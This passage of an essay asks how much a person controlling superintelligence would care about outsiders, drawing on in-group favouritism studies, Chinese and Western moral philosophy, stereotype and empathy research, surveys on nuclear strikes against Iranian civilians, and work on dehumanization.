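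Yamagishi's account seems to explain only part of why people favour real groups. The Americans who divided an imaginary $100 favoured their own groups although neither recipient would learn who had sent the money, and players in the 42-nation experiment favoured compatriots in private too. In support of his account, the pooled analysis of earlier experiments found less favouritism when one player simply divided the money. People probably favour their country partly because they expect something back and partly because they care about it.

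A controller could lose the part of in-group favouritism that rests on expected returns. Brewer likewise thinks that people limit their help to a group because unreturned help leaves the helper worse off, and that loss would be trivial to someone with millions of AI workers. This is good for outsiders in one respect, since the controller would have less reason to put compatriots first. But if people give their own group extra help only to keep its goodwill, a controller who no longer needed that goodwill would stop giving it, and nothing in the theory implies that they would give it to anyone else instead. Neither a Bolivian farmer nor the controller's old neighbours would then have anything to offer that the controller lacked.

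## Whether limited concern is a bias or a moral view

A superintelligence could tell its controller how many people a decision would kill, point out that the controller once condemned another ruler for the same thing, and set out every known argument for treating foreigners as equals. Outsiders could benefit from this advice if favouring one's own people is a mistake that good advice corrects. But if the controller believes that favouring their own people is right, the advice would only help them do it more efficiently.

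Here, a preference for one's own group is a *bias* if the person would give it up by their own standards after learning the facts and thinking hard, and a *moral view* if they would keep it. One woman in the valley town has never thought about the village below. When a friend tells her that the surplus water evaporates, she is embarrassed and votes to send it down. Her neighbour has thought about it for years and says the water belongs to the people whose grandparents built the dam.

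If limited concern is a bias rather than a moral view, people should favour their group less when asked what is right or after more thought, and should be uneasy about defending the preference in public. The little evidence there is leans towards a moral view. In the 60-country survey, asking people for the morally right division hardly changed their answers, and in the French survey the better reasoners cut the outsider's share most when the state was paying. But answering a question over the telephone is very different from years of argument with a brilliant adviser. Philosophers, who have come closer to that than most people, still disagree.

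To compare them, suppose a controller can use a month's output from a power station either to light a festival for their own people or to pump clean water to a foreign city with cholera.

### Mozi against Mencius

Mozi, who taught in China in about the fifth century BCE, blames partiality for large states attacking small ones and the strong oppressing the weak. In the Chinese Text Project's translation of *Universal Love III*, a chapter of the book named after him, he argues that people who regarded another state as they regard their own would not attack it.

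Mozi's critics said universal love was a fine idea that nobody could live by. He replied with two hypothetical choices. In the first, a man going to war, who may not come back, must leave his family with one of two friends. One friend thinks it impossible to look after a friend's parents as his own, and the other thinks it a duty. In the second, during a deadly plague, people must choose between a ruler who will not feed or nurse them and one who puts his people before himself. Mozi thinks that even those who scoff at universal love would pick the impartial friend and the impartial ruler, so their choices would contradict their words.

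Mozi's argument that partiality is a bias proves less than he wanted. In his examples, the partial friend lets his own friend go hungry and the partial ruler lets his own subjects starve, so both are selfish rather than loyal to their own group. A ruler who was devoted to his own people and cared little for anyone else would appeal strongly to those people in a plague. Only people across the border would have reason to avoid him, and outsiders like them don't choose who controls a superintelligence. Mozi also argues that a good son should love other people's parents so that they will love his in return, but this gives no reason to someone whose parents are already safe.

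Impartial concern can also endanger outsiders. One of Mozi's models is the sage-king Yu, who made war on the Prince of Miao for the good of the world, though the Miao might have preferred to be left alone. However, Mozi's followers used their skill in siege defence to help small states under attack, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mozi (Mo-tzu, c. 400s—300s B.C.E.)*.

Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BCE, thought that we should love some people more than others. In the Chinese Text Project's *Jin Xin I*, he says that a good man is affectionate to his parents, loving to people in general and kind to animals. Yi Zhi, a follower of Mozi, objected that we should love everyone equally and only begin with our parents. In the Chinese Text Project's *Teng Wen Gong I*, Mencius replies by asking whether Yi really thinks a man feels the same for his brother's child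 as for a neighbour's baby. He also points out that Yi favoured his own parents by giving them a lavish funeral, although Mohists taught that funerals should be plain. Mozi had used a similar argument against his critics, who he said acted impartially themselves.

Mencius thought that burial began with this kind of feeling. In ancient times, he says, some people threw their dead parents into a ditch. When they later passed by and saw foxes eating the bodies, they broke out in a sweat and hurried home for baskets and spades to bury them. If morality grows out of such feelings, thinking harder about it would give people no reason to drop their preference for kin.

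Mencius still thought people owed strangers a good deal, and he would have turned on the pumps. In the translation on the Wabash Center's site, he says that anyone who saw an infant about to fall into a well would be alarmed, and not because they wanted to please its parents. He also held that killing one innocent person is contrary to benevolence.

He also thought that power changes what a person owes. In the Chinese Text Project's *Li Lou II*, he compares Yu, whose task was to drain a great flood, with Yan Hui, a poor scholar who lived quietly in a back lane during a time of disorder. Yu felt that if anyone in the kingdom drowned, he had drowned them himself, and he passed his own door three times without going in. Mencius says that each would have done the same in the other's place, and that a private person may shut the door on a fight in the neighbourhood. A person who controls a superintelligence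 is in Yu's position.

A pupil once asked Mencius what the emperor Shun would have done if his father had committed murder. He answered that the minister of justice would have arrested the father, and that Shun could not have forbidden it. Shun would have thrown away the empire like a worn-out sandal, secretly carried his father off and lived happily with him by the sea. On this account, Shun may give up the throne for his father but may not use its power to protect him. If a controller accepted that distinction, the controller's partiality would do outsiders much less harm.

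But even Mencius's concern for outsiders was mixed with contempt. He dismissed a teacher from the southern state of Chu as a "shrike-tongued barbarian" and quoted with approval a song about attacking the barbarians of the west and north.

### Hume on confined generosity

David Hume thought partiality shapes people's ideas of right and wrong. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he observes that people care most about themselves, then about relations and acquaintances, and least about strangers. They judge one another by what is normal, so they blame a man who cares only for his family, but also one who puts a stranger's interests before his family's. Pomona College's *Hume on Excessive Impartiality* (2023) reproduces another passage, in which Hume says that affection naturally weakens from children to nephews, then to cousins and strangers,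 and that people come to see this order as a duty. Untaught morality therefore gives partiality "an additional force and influence". A controller with only these untaught ideas might feel guilty about choosing the pumps.

Hume considers benevolence too weak to protect strangers. In his account, a convention protects them. People see that they benefit from leaving others' possessions alone as long as others do the same, just as two men row a boat together without having promised to. But a controller whom nobody can rob gains little from such a convention, and Hume himself concluded that justice would not restrain us in dealing with creatures too weak to resist, though humanity would require us to treat them gently.

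Hume was more hopeful about plenty. He says rules of property exist because people's generosity is limited and goods are scarce. Nobody fences off the air, and friends who love one another share what they have. Mencius similarly observed that anyone who knocks on a door at dusk and asks for water or fire will get it, because everyone has enough, and he expected people to be good if grain were as plentiful. This supports the hope that a controller would eventually have enough, at least of things like medicine that a superintelligence could make cheaply. It offers less hope for land and energy, because a controller with vast projects might never have enough of them, and Hume called the desire to acquire things for ourselves and our nearest friends "insatiable, perpetual, universal".

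Hume also explains how people come to judge more fairly than they feel. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, he says we sympathise more with our countrymen than with foreigners, yet approve of the same qualities in China as in England. We correct for distance, as we do when judging the beauty of a face seen from far away, because people who each judged only from their own position could hardly talk to one another. But he adds that our passions "do not readily follow the determination of our judgment". The interviews in Seoul and Los Angeles fit this well, since they asked people only for a judgement.

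If Hume is right, a controller could know that the pumps matter more than the festival and still choose the festival. The correction also depends on whom the controller talks to, since one who talked mainly to like-minded colleagues and obedient machines would have less need of a point of view that foreigners could share.

### Singer's test for special duties

The philosopher Peter Singer regards much of this partiality as a mistake. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), he imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant beside a death. His general principle is that if people can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it. Distance makes no difference, so a Bengali ten thousand miles away has the same claim as a neighbour's child ten yards away.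 By that principle, the festival, like the muddy clothes, is too minor to justify letting people die.

Some readers have accepted Singer's argument and changed how they live. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* describes the essay as very influential in inspiring the modern effective giving movement. For these readers, partiality turned out to be something like a bias, though presumably far more people have read the essay, admired it and carried on as before.

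In *Outsiders* (2004), Singer wrote that critics had disputed whether a stranger has as strong a claim as a friend, relative or fellow citizen, but that nobody, as far as he knew, had disputed his earlier point about distance itself. He replies to the critics by asking which special duties we would want people to feel if we considered everyone's interests equally.

Parents' devotion to their children passes this test easily. Radical kibbutzim (Israeli socialist collectives) once raised children communally and frowned on parents who showed special love for their own, but mothers crept into the nursery at night to kiss their children. Suppressing such love would do more harm than good. Friendship passes because few people can live happily without it. Gratitude passes because rewarding those who help keeps cooperation going. Preference for one's own race fails because it has contributed to terrible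 crimes and done little good.

Preference for compatriots mostly fails too. The philosopher Robert Goodin defended it as a division of labour, in which each state cares for its own citizens as each hospital doctor cares for particular patients. Singer answers that this works only if every doctor has enough medicine, and some states have far too little. A thousand dollars is three times the average annual income in some countries but barely supports a family for a month in a rich one. Goodin's argument would be even weaker under a controller, because one person would control the resources that he assumes are divided among states.

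Singer's best evidence that a moral conviction can be mistaken comes from Henry Sidgwick's summary of Victorian moral opinion. Victorians, in Sidgwick's account, thought people owed special kindness to family, friends, neighbours, fellow-countrymen and "perhaps" members of their own race. People once felt as sure about race as they now feel about family, but Singer writes that even those who fought to defend segregation in the American South have largely come to accept that they were wrong.

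Reflection may not be enough to distinguish a bias from a moral view. A thoughtful Victorian might have kept his racial preference after much reflection, and his great-grandchildren would call it a prejudice. White Southerners changed their minds after a political struggle in which Black Americans confronted them with demands. A controller alone with an adviser would face no such demands and could end the conversation at any time.

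Singer also quotes Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who said that its men must be "honest, decent, loyal and friendly to members of our blood" and to nobody else. Himmler cared whether other peoples lived in comfort or starved only so far as Germany needed slaves. Nearly everyone admires the virtues he named, but he openly limited them to his own people, so an adviser who pointed out the limit would have told him nothing new.

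In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Singer argued that reasoning tends to push people beyond such limits, and compared it to stepping onto an escalator. People who defend their conduct to their group have to offer reasons that others can accept, so they can't just say that it suits them. Once they grant that their own interests count for no more than their neighbours', they will find it hard to explain why their group's interests should count for more than another group's.

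That last step is the weakest, because someone can consistently hold that all people should put their own first. This rule treats everyone alike, so Singer would have to show that it works out badly for people in general. He could easily show this if one person controlled superintelligence, since the rule would leave most of humanity with nobody able to look after them. This argument is probably the most likely to persuade a decent controller who believes in partiality, because it starts from that controller's own principle.

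### What defenders of partiality still owe to outsiders

In the 1990s, Samuel Scheffler gave one of the strongest reasons to think a wise controller would remain partial. He argued that valuing a friendship for its own sake partly means seeing a friend's needs as giving one reasons to act that other people's needs do not. A person who stopped seeing such reasons would have lost their friends, which is hard to call an improvement in judgement. Scheffler also took seriously the objection, made on behalf of outsiders, that special duties further advantage people who are already fortunate in their associates. This objection would have great force if those associates controlled a superintelligence.

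Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, extends the defence of partiality to nations. He thinks an attachment can create special duties if it is valuable in itself and not founded on injustice, and that national communities meet both conditions. A ruling caste presumably would not meet them. But Miller says partiality to compatriots must be balanced against respect for everyone's human rights, including the duty not to harm people, and against fair dealing between nations.

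John Rawls took a similar position in *The Law of Peoples*. He held that well-ordered peoples must help "burdened societies" establish decent governments, but he saw no reason to reduce inequality of wealth between peoples once all of them had such governments and the duty of assistance had been met. Singer objects that many individuals would die of hunger or preventable disease first. This is a serious gap in the cholera case, because Rawls directs aid at building institutions.

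Thomas Pogge puts most weight on the duty not to harm. He argues that special ties can add to what people owe their compatriots without lowering the minimum they owe everyone else, so a benefit to fellow citizens does not excuse an injury to foreigners. He also argues that imposing economic rules that foreseeably and avoidably keep people poor harms them. A controller would decide the rules for the whole world, so on Pogge's view much of what looks like neglect by a controller would be harm.

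Even the Victorian morality that Sidgwick described included a duty of rescue. After listing special ties, he adds that people owe everyone they deal with the small services they can give without inconvenience, and that those in "distress or urgent need" have a claim to special kindness. Someone with millions of AI workers could give a foreign city almost anything it needed without inconvenience.

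So these defences of partiality would let a controller build better schools at home than abroad, but they don't support flooding a foreign valley for cheap electricity. Sidgwick and Miller would very probably also put the pumps before the festival. If a controller's limited concern took this philosophical form, outsiders would live in an unequal but mostly tolerable world.

Giving outsiders a small weight is different from accepting a duty to them. Suppose a controller adds up benefits, gives outsiders a weight of 0.01, and counts one life as worth a million pleasant evenings. A foreigner's life is then worth ten thousand insiders' evenings, so a festival that gives ten million insiders a pleasant evening is worth as much as a thousand foreign lives. Someone who accepts a duty of rescue doesn't weigh lives against evenings in this way.

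Ordinary partial people may not hold the philosophers' version. Most people in the interviews called distant robbery and rape wrong, which suggests that they accept a duty not to harm outsiders. The surveys about dividing money provide less evidence about rescue, because both recipients were described as having the same standard of living. They show whom people favour when needs are equal, but the controller's hardest choices would arise when needs are very unequal.

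### Whether concern widens

Even a settled moral view can change over a lifetime, and researchers have some evidence about what changes it. In 2010 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues published experiments from 15 populations, ranging from foragers and herders to American wage-earners. In one experiment, people divided a sum of money with an anonymous member of their own community. People gave more if they lived where households bought more of their food, or if they followed Christianity or Islam. Henrich and colleagues suggest that norms of fairness to strangers developed along with markets and world religions. The recipients were local, however, so the experiments did not test fairness to foreigners.

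In 2019, Martin Lang and colleagues studied more than 2,200 people in 15 societies. In one game, players divided coins between two cups, which might belong to a fellow believer nearby and one far away. For each coin, the player privately picked a cup and then rolled a die with two colours. One colour meant the coin went into the chosen cup, and the other meant it went into the other cup. Because nobody else knew which cup the player had picked, the player could cheat without being caught on any one roll, but over many rolls cheating would show up as an uneven split. People who saw their god as watching and punishing wrongdoers favoured local people less, and in a second game they gave more to distant fellow believers.

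Belief in a watchful god could restrain even a controller who had no earthly rival, so it is one of the few protections that absolute power would not remove. But it mainly protected people of the same faith, and the results for people of other religions varied from place to place. The 42-nation cooperation experiment also found no reliable link between religion and how much people favoured compatriots, so religion can't be relied on to widen concern across borders.

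In 2016, the psychologist Charlie Crimston and colleagues published a scale that measures the "moral circle" directly. It asks people to place 30 kinds of being, from relatives to foreigners, animals and plants, in zones running from an inner circle of concern to outside it altogether. A high score may therefore reflect concern for forests as much as concern for foreigners. Kelly Kirkland and colleagues used the scale in 36 countries and reported in 2023 that people had smaller circles where they trusted others less, saw their society as breaking down or perceived more inequality. They found no such link with official measures of inequality. These are correlations, and people with narrow concern may also be slower to trust.

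Moral circles can also shrink. Germany in the 1920s had busy markets, universities and full churches, yet within two decades its government had made Jews outsiders by law and was murdering them, though many came from families that had lived there for generations. Concern for people nearby can weaken too. Singer points out that people in large cities barely speak to their neighbours, and doubts whether they still have special duties to them. These cases fit Jetter's doubts that universalism grows steadily.

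Mozi thought that rulers could change morals within a generation. He gave the example of Jing, where people ate one meal a day and had to lean on walls to walk because their lord liked slender waists. In Yue, soldiers ran into burning boats because their lord admired courage. Mozi said universal love would be far easier and lacked only a superior to encourage it with rewards and punishments. A controller could widen or narrow a whole people's concern in this way, but would have no superior to change the controller's own.

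## Rival and stigmatized populations

Most people care about some outsiders more than others. An American who would drive a stranded Canadian to the airport may want Iran bombed, and may cross the street to avoid a homeless man from his own town. Social psychologists have tried to predict which groups people help, ignore or attack, and much seems to depend on what people believe about a group's intentions and abilities.

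### Warm or cold, capable or incapable

Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002), in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, argued that people judge groups by their warmth, meaning whether members seem friendly and well-meaning, and their competence, meaning whether members seem able to carry out their intentions. Both impressions come largely from the group's position in society. People tend to see a group as cold if it competes with them, and as competent if it has high status.

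Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2007), in *The BIAS Map*, linked these impressions to behaviour. In their account, people actively help groups that seem warm and harass groups that seem cold. Competence affects more passive treatment, as people associate with groups that seem capable and neglect groups that don't.

| How people see the group | Usual feeling | American examples | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
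| Warm and capable | Admiration | Middle-class people, Christians | Help and association |
| Warm but incapable | Pity | Elderly and disabled people | Help, but also neglect |
| Capable but cold | Envy | Rich people, Asian Americans | Association, but also attack |
| Cold and incapable | Contempt | Homeless people, drug addicts | Neglect and attack |

The village with the failing wells would probably arouse pity, because its people are poor and threaten nobody. Rival nations that seem strong are more likely to arouse envy, and stigmatized minorities contempt, although people have often seen Jewish minorities as rivals instead. If the model is right, poor foreigners mainly risk neglect, strong rivals mainly risk attack, and despised minorities risk both.

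Cuddy and colleagues surveyed 616 people, including a representative American sample, and ran two experiments with 350 more. The results fitted the model, and people's feelings about a group were a better predictor than their stereotypes of how they would treat it. But the studies relied on people's answers and did not observe their behaviour. Researchers using the model also tend to ask how society sees a group, because people admit to other people's prejudices more readily than to their own. The answers probably describe a society's shared prejudices well, but they are a poorer guide to any one person, including a controller.

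A 2009 experiment by Peter Caprariello, Amy Cuddy and Susan Fiske supports the explanation of where the impressions come from. They described an imaginary group of immigrants to participants and varied its status and how much it would compete with people already in the country. Participants judged the group more competent when its status was high and colder when it would compete more.

The model also holds up fairly well outside the United States. According to In-Mind's *Social Judgment*, people in most societies studied so far rate their own group as both warm and competent, and see out-groups as lacking warmth, competence or both. In 2009 Cuddy and colleagues found mixed reputations, high on one quality and low on the other, in seven European and three East Asian societies, though the East Asian participants did not rate their own groups highest on both. Federica Durante and colleagues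 compared 38 nations in 2017 and found that mixed reputations were most common in countries with moderate conflict, such as the United States, and less common in very peaceful or very violent ones. The researchers suggest that people in violent countries may need to distinguish clearly between friends and foes.

Critics doubt that warmth and competence are the qualities people notice first. In studies that Alex Koch and colleagues published in 2016, participants who could sort groups in any way they liked sorted them mainly by wealth and power and by whether a group's beliefs were traditional or progressive. A controller who thought this way might rank a like-minded foreigner above a fellow citizen with the wrong politics. Colin Leach, Naomi Ellemers and Manuela Barreto argued in 2007 that "warmth" mixes friendliness with honesty, and that honesty matters more, at least when people judge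 their own group.

Fiske and colleagues think a group's reputation depends on its status and on whether it competes with others, and a controller's power would change both. No other country could compete with a controller, so old rivals might eventually seem less cold. But machines that did everything better would lower the status of almost every population, and most of humanity might start to look incapable. Fiske and colleagues' model would then predict fewer attacks on rivals and more neglect of everybody. The years before that could be the most dangerous for rivals, since Amy Cuddy writes that envious stereotypes have historically preceded violence in times of social threat or economic instability.

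### Feeling more for one side

A compassionate controller may not treat rivals decently. In *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm*, Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2017) tested whether general compassion leads people to treat rival groups better. They suspected that a person's overall empathy would matter less than their *parochial empathy*, the difference between their empathy for their own group and for another group. Earlier interviews had found that people who committed or attempted extreme violence against another group often had a great deal of empathy for their own.

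In the first of three experiments, 84 Americans believed they were on a team of English speakers competing against Arabic speakers to solve puzzles. They read about things that had supposedly happened to eight members of each team, such as falling seriously ill, and rated how good and how bad each event made them feel. They could then solve up to 20 extra puzzles, and each correct answer earned ten cents for the Arab Red Crescent Society. A week later, 68 of them said what share of American visas should go to Arabs, and divided a small bonus between victims of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing and civilian victims of drone strikes in Afghanistan and Yemen.

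On a scale of 0 to 100, average empathy was 80.7 for the Americans and 78.3 for the Arabs. The gap was small, but Bruneau and colleagues found that people with a larger gap did less for Arabs on every measure. The correlations were a little over 0.24, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation between people.

The other two experiments, on Hungarians' attitudes to refugees and Greeks' attitudes to Germans, also measured general empathy. In all three countries, people who felt more empathy for the other group were more willing to help it, but people who felt more empathy for their own group were less willing. In Hungary and Greece, this was still true among people with the same general empathy. Bruneau and colleagues were studying passive harm, their term for withholding help or stopping others from giving it. Pacific Standard's *The Many Sides of Empathy* (2018) gives the example of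 refusing aid that could prevent a terrorist attack on the other group.

A person who grieves for their own country's soldiers may, because of that grief, be a worse controller for the country that killed them. Asking whether a candidate is kind would not reveal this. Empathy can also reverse. *Empathy During Crises*, a 2025 paper on attitudes to refugees, reports that people in competition sometimes feel pleasure at the other side's pain.

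General empathy still has some value. *The negative impact of xenophobia on compassion with suffering out-group members is attenuated by trait empathy* (2022) reports that xenophobia reduces compassion less in people who are more empathetic in general. An earlier study by Bruneau and colleagues, *Minding the Gap*, showed that the difference in empathy between two invented groups shrank when people read a short account of what an individual was thinking. An AI adviser could provide such accounts for any number of foreigners, but a controller would have to be willing to read them.

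### Iranian civilians and American soldiers

Rivals at war can lose far more than help. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) reports a 2015 investigation into whether Americans have come to regard using nuclear weapons and killing civilians as taboo. Polls about Hiroshima suggested that they had. Americans' approval of Truman's decision to drop the bombs fell from 85% in August 1945 (Stanford News, 2017) to 45% by 2015 (*Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, The National Interest). But the people polled did not have to choose between foreign civilians and their own soldiers, as the American government believed it had to in 1945.

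Sagan and Valentino therefore described a war that Iran had started and that had already killed more than 10,000 American troops. The president could end it with a ground invasion, which would kill another 20,000 Americans, or by striking an Iranian city from the air. The strike came in three versions:

- a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 civilians
- a nuclear attack that would kill 2 million civilians
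- a conventional attack that would kill 100,000 civilians.

About 60% of respondents said they would approve of the nuclear strike, whether it killed 100,000 civilians or 2 million. The smaller strike kills five Iranians for each American soldier saved, and the larger kills 100. Someone who compared only the numbers of deaths would have to value an Iranian life at less than 0.2 of an American soldier's to favour the smaller strike, and at less than 0.01 to favour the larger.

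Those weights are probably too low for many respondents, because people can approve of a president's decision without wanting it. When Sagan and Valentino asked people which option they preferred, fewer than half chose to kill 2 million civilians rather than invade. More chose the strike that would kill 100,000, so the number of deaths mattered to some people. Others preferred the invasion but would have accepted the killing of 2 million civilians if somebody else had ordered it. This makes it less likely that the public, or the controller's own friends, would object to harming foreigners.

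Some respondents had motives beyond saving soldiers. In another version, the United States could end the war by letting Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, stay on as a spiritual leader without political power and promising not to prosecute him for war crimes. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) reports that 41.1% chose this deal, but 40.3% preferred to kill 100,000 civilians with a nuclear weapon. Preble interprets this as a desire for vengeance. One respondent wrote that Muslims "need to be taught a lesson", and another wrote "Kill the cockroaches". Such respondents may have counted Iranian deaths as a benefit, which would mean giving Iranian lives a negative weight. Stanford News reports that Republicans, older people and supporters of the death penalty were more likely to approve of using nuclear weapons.

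In the scenario, Iran attacked first, so someone who followed the norms of revenge and collective responsibility in Curry's codebook could feel righteous about bombing a city whose residents had no say in Iran's attack. Preble notes that Americans might be less willing to kill civilians in a war that their country started.

Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) challenged Sagan and Valentino's conclusion in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, which repeated one of the main questions with several variations. They conclude that Americans strongly believe it is wrong to target civilians, and that a majority would probably oppose such a strike in a real war. According to UMass Amherst, respondents who were asked to think about law and ethics before the question about the city were much less likely to approve of attacking it, even if they knew little about the laws of war. Later, *Breaking Bad* argued that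 survey experiments like Sagan and Valentino's prime Americans to accept war crimes. The two sides continued the argument in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, where they also say that they share the aim of strengthening such norms.

Both sides may be partly right. Many Americans seem to hold a rule against killing foreign civilians but don't think of it when a question mentions only casualties and victory. An earlier question can be enough to remind them of it. A controller's decision might then depend heavily on whether an AI adviser raised the ethics of an attack before or after listing its advantages.

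Americans aren't unusual in this. In 2022 Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino published similar experiments with people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. In all four, large numbers were willing to support using nuclear weapons when these had a military advantage, even if many foreign civilians would die. All four countries have nuclear weapons and are allies or close partners, so the experiments are weak evidence about the rest of the world.

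### How far to trust hypothetical answers

One study suggests that people can be more hostile on paper than in person. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple. They visited 251 hotels and restaurants, and only one turned them away. When LaPiere later wrote to ask whether these places would accept Chinese guests, more than nine in ten of those that replied said they would not. The people who answered the letters may not have been the ones who had served the couple, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

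People answering a survey about bombing Iran face no consequences for their answers and don't have to look at the victims. The scenario also gave them few choices, and when Sagan and Valentino added a peace deal, two in five chose it. These are good reasons not to treat the 60% as an estimate of how many Americans would bomb a city if they were president.

Evidence from real wars points the other way. In a 1944 poll about what to do with Japan, 13% of Americans chose "kill all Japanese". In November 1945, 53.5% said that dropping both atomic bombs had been right, and another 22.7% wished that the United States had quickly dropped many more before Japan could surrender. The 1945 respondents were judging real deaths, although they had not ordered them and had just come through a long war.

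A controller's decisions would also resemble the survey more than LaPiere's visits. To refuse service, a hotel clerk had to turn away two polite people standing in front of him. A controller would read options and estimated casualties on a screen, and machines would carry out the choice. The survey answers are therefore probably better evidence about a controller than about most people, who never make such decisions. They show that an ordinary person could approve of killing a rival's civilians in enormous numbers, but not how likely that is, and small changes in presentation can shift them a lot.

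### Stigma and citizenship

A rival can be at least as strong as the group that fears it, while stigmatized people are usually weak and live nearby, like the tanners in the valley town. In 1963 the sociologist Erving Goffman described stigma as an attribute that deeply discredits a person, so that others see the attribute before the person.

Bruce Link and Jo Phelan offered a more exact definition of stigma in 2001. In their account, people pick out a difference and label it, associate the label with bad qualities, and begin to treat those who carry it as "them" rather than "us". The labelled people then lose status and suffer discrimination. This counts as stigma only if the people doing the labelling have enough power for it to have serious consequences. They point out that patients in a psychiatric hospital may call the staff cold and arrogant "pill pushers", but the staff do not become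 a stigmatized group, because the patients can't affect the staff's jobs, homes or friendships.

A controller would have that power over everyone, so a dislike that once led them not to invite somebody to dinner could determine where millions of people were allowed to live.

Sharing a country with the controller might not help, although many of the studies of money and cooperation found that people favour compatriots. Participants were asked about a compatriot in general, and most probably imagined a typical one, not a beggar or a member of a despised minority. Citizenship also protects people mainly through institutions. Members of a minority can go to court, vote, or work for an employer who needs staff more than he dislikes them, but a controller could make all three useless. People who live side by side also have more reasons to resent each other than people an ocean apart, such as a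 place at a school or a house on the same street.

### Rating people on a scale of evolution

Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues (2015), in *The Ascent of Man*, measured how openly people will say that some groups are less human than others. Participants saw the well-known picture of human evolution, in which five silhouettes run from an ape-like ancestor to a modern human. They then used a slider, scored from 0 to 100, to show how "evolved" they considered the average member of each group. The researchers call a low rating *blatant dehumanization*.

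Americans rated Europeans, Australians and Japanese people about as highly as themselves, and South Koreans, Chinese people and Mexican immigrants somewhat lower. They rated Arabs and Muslims lowest. The instructions, which said that some people seem no different from lower animals, probably don't explain these answers, because another 96 Americans who saw no instructions gave nearly the same ratings to the groups the researchers compared.

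The table shows the average gap between people's ratings of their own group and of others in several of the studies.

| Who gave the ratings | Group rated | Points below their own group |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | Arabs | 10.6 |
| Americans | Muslims | 14.0 |
| Americans, about two weeks after the Boston bombing | Arabs | 15.6 |
| Britons, days after two Muslim converts murdered a soldier in London | Muslims | 21.0 |
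| Hungarians | Roma | 29.0 |

The Roma have lived in Hungary for centuries, and most are citizens. The gap for Roma was the largest in the table, and the 906 Hungarians were the only nationally representative sample. The gaps cannot be compared exactly because the countries and samples differ, but the result does not support the idea that people see fellow citizens as more human than foreigners. Answers varied widely, so many Hungarians must have seen little or no difference.

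Hungarians who rated the Roma as less evolved felt less compassion after reading a real news report about football hooligans who had threatened Roma schoolchildren with bottles. They also gave less of an imaginary budget to integrating the Roma and more to improving streets and squares, and they were more supportive of measures such as reducing Roma people's access to social housing. These patterns held after the researchers controlled for how much participants disliked the Roma.

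Americans who gave Arabs lower ratings wanted to admit fewer Arab immigrants and were more likely to support torture and bombing a whole country that sheltered terrorists. In one study they also gave less real money to victims of drone strikes, though the sum was only 50 cents. After the Boston bombing, lower ratings correlated strongly with agreement with a Twitter post calling for all Muslims to be wiped out. In the first study, general empathy was unrelated to the ratings, much as Bruneau and colleagues would expect. People who thought that superior groups should dominate inferior ones consistently gave lower ratings.

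A rival can receive the same treatment. *The enemy as animal* (Bruneau and Kteily, 2017) surveyed 521 Israelis and 354 Palestinians during the 2014 Gaza war. Both sides gave each other extremely low ratings, to about the same degree, although Israel was far stronger. Weakness evidently does not make a people think better of its enemy, so outsiders could not assume that a controller from a historically oppressed group would be gentler.

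Apart from the comparisons over time, these studies are correlational. They show that people who rate a group as less evolved are more willing to see it harmed, but not that the rating causes this willingness. The gap between Americans' ratings of themselves and of Arabs widened after the Boston bombing mostly because Americans rated themselves more highly. Only those who blamed Islamic terrorism rated Arabs lower.

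### Do people harm those they see as human?

Many researchers explain such results with the simple theory that people naturally hold back from hurting other humans but lose this inhibition when they see a group as less than human. The theory offers some hope, because it implies that a controller who could be brought to see the Roma or the Iranians as fully human would stop wanting to hurt them.

In *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, the psychologist Harriet Over (2019) argues that this explanation is mostly wrong. Her main points are these:

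- Comparing people to animals need not degrade them. American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on their own flag, and parents call their toddlers little monkeys.
- Propaganda that compares a group to vermin usually also accuses it of things that only humans can do. The Nazis called Jews parasites and worms, but also swindlers, traitors and murderers, and nobody accuses a rat of treason.
- Researchers have mostly measured humanity by asking about good qualities, such as civility and warmth. Spite, jealousy and disloyalty are just as human, and people readily attribute them to outsiders.
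- Being seen as less than human doesn't always put anyone in danger. People treasure their dogs, and British people give more to the main animal welfare charity than to the best-known charity for the homeless.

Over also argues that people often persecute a group because of the human qualities they see in it. People who believe that a group is cunning and full of hatred see it as a threat, and people who believe that it has committed crimes see hurting it as justice. White mobs in the American South often presented lynching as punishment of the guilty. Torturers also humiliate their victims, which would be pointless if the victims couldn't feel ashamed. She thinks that propagandists use animal comparisons because one word such as "louse" can suggest that a group is dirty, lowly and dangerous at once.

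Other researchers replied when the journal published her article in 2021. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, argue that she attacks a straw man, because most of their field studies people who see others as somewhat lacking in human qualities and does not claim that they mistake anyone for an animal. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, agree that she exaggerates the claims she criticises, but think her positive suggestions raise questions the field needs to answer.

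The brain-scanning study *Denying Humanity*, by Bruneau, Jacoby and colleagues, bears on whether rating a group as less evolved is only a strong way of expressing dislike. Participants judged ten groups, including Europeans, Muslims and rats, and their brains responded differently when they rated how evolved a group was than when they rated how much they disliked it. This suggests that the two judgements are distinct, but not that the first causes harm. In a doctoral thesis, Johnson (2023) examined doubts about the evolution scale and recommended that researchers keep using it. Kteily and Landry discuss the sceptics in their review *Dehumanization*, but still see growing evidence that people openly liken some groups to animals and that this matters for hostility.

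In 2021 Florence Enock, Over and colleagues tested Over's point about bad qualities directly, and the results supported it. The study asked people about immigrants, criminals and political opponents. Participants attributed good human traits more to their own group and bad human traits, such as corruption and jealousy, more to the others, but they did not treat the others as less human overall. Because the test used lists of traits, it doesn't explain why thousands of people were willing to move a slider towards an ape.

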